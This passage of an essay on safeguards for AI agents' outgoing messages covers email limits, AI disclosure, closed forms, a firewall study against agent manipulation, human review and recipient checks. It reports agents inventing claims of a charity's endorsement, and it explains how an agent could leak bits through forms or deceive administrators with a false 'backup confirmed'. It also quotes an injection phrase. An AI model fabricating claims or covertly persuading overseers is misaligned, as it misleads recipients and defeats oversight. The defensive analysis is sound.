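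Even an agent that sends many messages can stay well under such a limit. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that its Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, or roughly 21 a day. Most contained false claims. Only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had made up most of the addresses, a mistake that deployers shouldn't rely on to stop false messages.

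The emails became less accurate as the agents sent more of them. Heifer International, a charity, had turned down two of the agents. An agent told the others that Heifer's reply was "social proof", and after dozens of emails the agents were claiming that Heifer had validated their tool and was deploying it globally. In a second campaign, most of the agents were accurate at first but started making things up after five to ten emails. A low limit on the number of emails would have reduced the number of false messages and perhaps also the proportion that were false.

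A strict limit can delay an urgent warning, such as one about an outage. The deployer can avoid this by naming one person the agent may always contact.

### Saying that the sender is an AI

Ordinary products can make an agent look like a person, as the false accounts in the July test did. Nylas advertises its agent mailboxes as "indistinguishable from a human-operated account" to anyone who deals with them. A recipient who knows the sender is an AI can ask who is responsible for it and whether any person wants what it is requesting.

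The mail software should add the notice, because an agent asked to add it could leave it out. The notice should also name the deployer. The letter to Pike disclosed that the sender was an AI system, but it was signed with the model's name, Claude Opus 4.5, and Willison saw several people blame Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment.

A notice that a message comes from an AI agent takes almost no effort to add, but some recipients will ignore messages that carry one, and it doesn't make anyone immune to persuasion. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo describes hearing from AI agents that were organising an event. Schiavo knew what they were and didn't think they would feel joy or frustration about it. But the words "PRIMARY HOPE" still appealed to Schiavo's ego, and Schiavo sent the agents three emails within a day, offering to help. Schiavo thinks the flattery was probably unintentional.

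### Fixed forms in place of free text

Free text lets an agent argue. Constantin reports that during the July test, the agent answered a warning about its code with "I don't think your warning is fair". An agent that can only choose from a menu of replies could not send that.

A menu also limits how much information the agent can pass on. Choosing one of eight options conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so 20 messages convey at most 60 bits. If the agent may also stay silent when a message is due, it has nine options each time, and the maximum rises to about 63 bits. The agent could convey more by varying when it sends messages, but the deployer can prevent this by sending them on a schedule.

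A page of English has about 3,000 characters. Ordinary prose is so predictable that each character carries roughly one bit of information, so the page carries about 3,000 bits. If the agent sends gibberish instead, the same page can hold almost 20,000 bits.

Sixty bits is still enough to send a random ten-character password of letters and digits to a reader who knows the code. A form is therefore a poor defence against an agent with an accomplice and plenty of time, but it is much better at stopping an agent from persuading an honest administrator to do something.

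The number of bits in a message is a poor measure of how much harm it can do. An agent could persuade an administrator to delete the old column by falsely ticking a single box marked "backup confirmed". Software should fill in any field it can check, such as by querying the backup system to see whether last night's backup exists. The agent would then choose only what to request.

### A closed protocol between agents

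Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, tested a more elaborate kind of form. In their setting, a user's AI assistant plans a trip, looks for a home or buys insurance by talking to a service provider's agent, which may try to manipulate the assistant or get private data out of it.

The first of their two firewalls converts everything the provider's agent writes:

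1. A language model reads the message and fills in a form made for that kind of task, with fields such as star rating and price per night.
2. An ordinary program checks the form. It deletes any field that isn't in the specification and any value of the wrong type.
3. The program replaces names with labels. If a provider calls its hotel "ignore previous instructions", the assistant reads only "hotel_3".

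An attacker may fool the language model in the first step, but the program follows fixed rules and the form has no field for an argument. In one test, the provider's agent promoted a house that was $35,000 over budget, calling it a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and mentioning two other serious buyers. Without the firewall, the assistant recommended buying it. With the firewall, the assistant received only facts such as the price and the number of bedrooms, found that the price was too high and asked for other options.

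The second firewall limits the user data that reaches the assistant. For example, it replaces a full home address with "London region". The firewall never reads the provider's messages, so the provider's agent can't use them to make it break its rules.

Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the design against a benchmark of 864 attacks. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the three kinds of task:

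| Assistant | Manipulation, no firewalls | Manipulation, both firewalls | Data extraction, no firewalls | Data extraction, both firewalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.4% | 3.4% | 84.7% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.7% | 4.2% | 72.9% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 1.0% | 37.9% | 10.2% |

The closed format provided most of the protection against manipulation. On the travel tasks, the converter alone cut GPT-5's manipulation rate from 55.3% to 1.1%, while hiding data alone cut it to 30.8%. Each firewall helped considerably against data extraction, and the two together worked best.

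The assistants' plans generally got slightly better ratings with the firewalls on, perhaps because the assistants had less sales talk to distract them. But in the data-extraction tests, GPT-5's plans covered 91.5% of the required items with the firewalls on, down from 96.6% without them.

About three-quarters of the manipulation that still succeeded steered the user's choices, mostly by offering valid but unnecessary insurance. The firewall also passes a false price if the number is plausible. Abdelnabi and colleagues concede that the firewall may make such fraud harder to spot, because it removes pushy language that can be a warning sign.

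The study protected an AI assistant from someone else's agent. To protect an administrator from the deployer's own agent, the converter would have to sit between them, and nobody seems to have measured how well that works with people. The case for it is still good, because an administrator who never sees the agent's arguments can't be persuaded by them. The design would do less to stop leaks, because its forms have 112 to 217 fields and a single price below €1,000, given to the cent, can carry almost 17 bits.

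Closed forms suit tasks with a known vocabulary. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect more trouble with open-ended work such as writing code, where more fields would have to hold free text. A coding agent's deployer could require the agent to use a form when it asks administrators for access or for changes to live systems. Bug reports need room for explanation, so the agent would send them as ordinary text to developers who can't grant such requests.

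### Human review before sending

When an agent has to write freely to people outside the company, the deployer can have a person read each message first. Willison considers this the minimum for unsolicited email and argues that only a human should decide to take up a stranger's time.

Products are making this review optional. By default, Claude asks for approval before it sends, answers or forwards email through its Gmail connector, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. In automatic mode, it sends without asking unless an automated check flags the message or the organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. In company accounts, the owner decides whether staff may skip approval. *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks*, an August 2026 entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents and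 hazards, reports no actual harm.

Reviewers tire of approving messages just as they tire of approving commands, so review works best alongside a low limit on the number of messages. Software can also decide the easy cases, as in the design by Tran and colleagues, where it allows, redacts or refuses most messages itself and asks the user about the rest. Medical details may be acceptable in a message to a health service, for example, but not to a restaurant. A deployer could also require approval for the first message to anyone new and check later replies more lightly.

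To test whether an agent picks the right recipients, Nylas recommends a trial of at least 14 days in which the agent writes messages and chooses recipients but the software sends nothing. A person then checks the list, and a single wrong recipient means that the agent isn't ready. This is a sensible test, but an agent that wrote 20 messages a day and made no mistakes in all 280 could still have a true error rate of about 1%. At that rate, if it sent 200 messages a day, about two a day would go to the wrong person.

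Reviewers can catch a wrong recipient or a rude tone more easily than a false statement. A reviewer who reads "Heifer International validated our tool" has no reason to doubt it unless they ask Heifer.

### Checks by the recipient

Recipients can often check a request better than the sender's reviewer can, because they know their own systems. Their checks also work against human impostors and agents that belong to someone else.

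The first control is to confirm a request through a separate channel, meaning one the agent can't write to. If a ticket says that a developer wants an old database column deleted, the administrator can phone the developer at the number in the company directory, not one given in the ticket. A chat message doesn't confirm the request if the agent can post from the developer's account. Support from other accounts in the same discussion doesn't confirm it either, since one agent may control them all. A call takes a few minutes, which is reasonable for deleting data but too long for correcting a typo.

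A second safeguard is to require two people to approve. If each would approve 2% of bad requests, and they decide independently, both would approve only 0.04%. Over 100 bad requests, the chance that at least one gets through falls from 87% to about 4%. But if the second person trusts the first, the rate stays at 2% and the extra approval only adds delay. The second person should look at the database or the backup before seeing the first person's verdict. The system should choose the approvers, because otherwise an agent can seek out the two people most likely to approve. It also must not count approvals from accounts that an agent controls.

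Finally, recipients can treat whatever an agent writes as unverified, however well it reads. An agent's ticket doesn't show that the user wants the change, that the facts are right or that anybody with authority has agreed. The ticket system can label such requests and hold them until someone has filled in who approved the change and what evidence they checked. AISI similarly urges organisations to be cautious in verifying code and contributions from outside. Requiring this check is more reliable than depending on individual vigilance, such as that of the maintainer who refused the malicious change in July.

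A deployer can require its own staff to follow these procedures, but not a volunteer maintainer or a small charity. The less the deployer can influence how recipients check requests, the stricter its limits on the agent's outgoing messages should be.

### The user who asked for advice

Most of these controls fail when the recipient is the agent's own user. Suppose a developer asks the coding agent why an update keeps failing. The agent answers that an old column is causing the failure and gives the developer a command that deletes it. The developer has the database password and runs the command.

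Any list of approved recipients has to include the user. Limiting the agent to five messages would make it useless, and limiting it to a menu of eight answers would make it nearly useless. The user already knows that the adviser is an AI, so disclosing this would tell them nothing new. Having a person review each message before it arrives would mean hiring someone to do what the user wanted the agent for, and the user is normally the reviewer.

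Users have good reason to trust the agent, because its advice is usually right and checking all of it would take as long as doing the work. They may also be asking because they can't judge the answer themselves. If the agent confidently tells a user that a column is unused when it isn't, and the user deletes it, the damage to the database is the same whether the agent was mistaken or lying.

A bad suggestion does more harm when more users receive it. If 10,000 users of the same model get the same bad suggestion and each has a one in 1,000 chance of following it, an average of ten will do so, whether or not they decide independently. Limits on a single agent can't detect this because no single user receives an unusual number of messages.

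The remaining controls make advice easier to check and limit the damage from mistakes. The deployer can have the agent supply a harmless test with any risky command, such as a query that shows whether anything still uses a column the command would delete. A second model can review the command without seeing the conversation that made it sound reasonable, though it may make the same mistakes as the first. The developer's everyday login can be read-only, so that deleting anything requires a separate request for access. The database can require a second person's approval for the few actions that nobody can undo, even when the request comes from a senior developer who is sure it is right.

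No such safeguard covers advice about the user's own life. When someone asks an agent whether to sign a contract or leave a job, there is usually no administrator to consult and no system that could refuse the action. The user can ask someone else or wait a day, but the deployer can't require either without taking over a decision that belongs to the user. The user's protection therefore depends mainly on whether the agent's advice is honest and sound.
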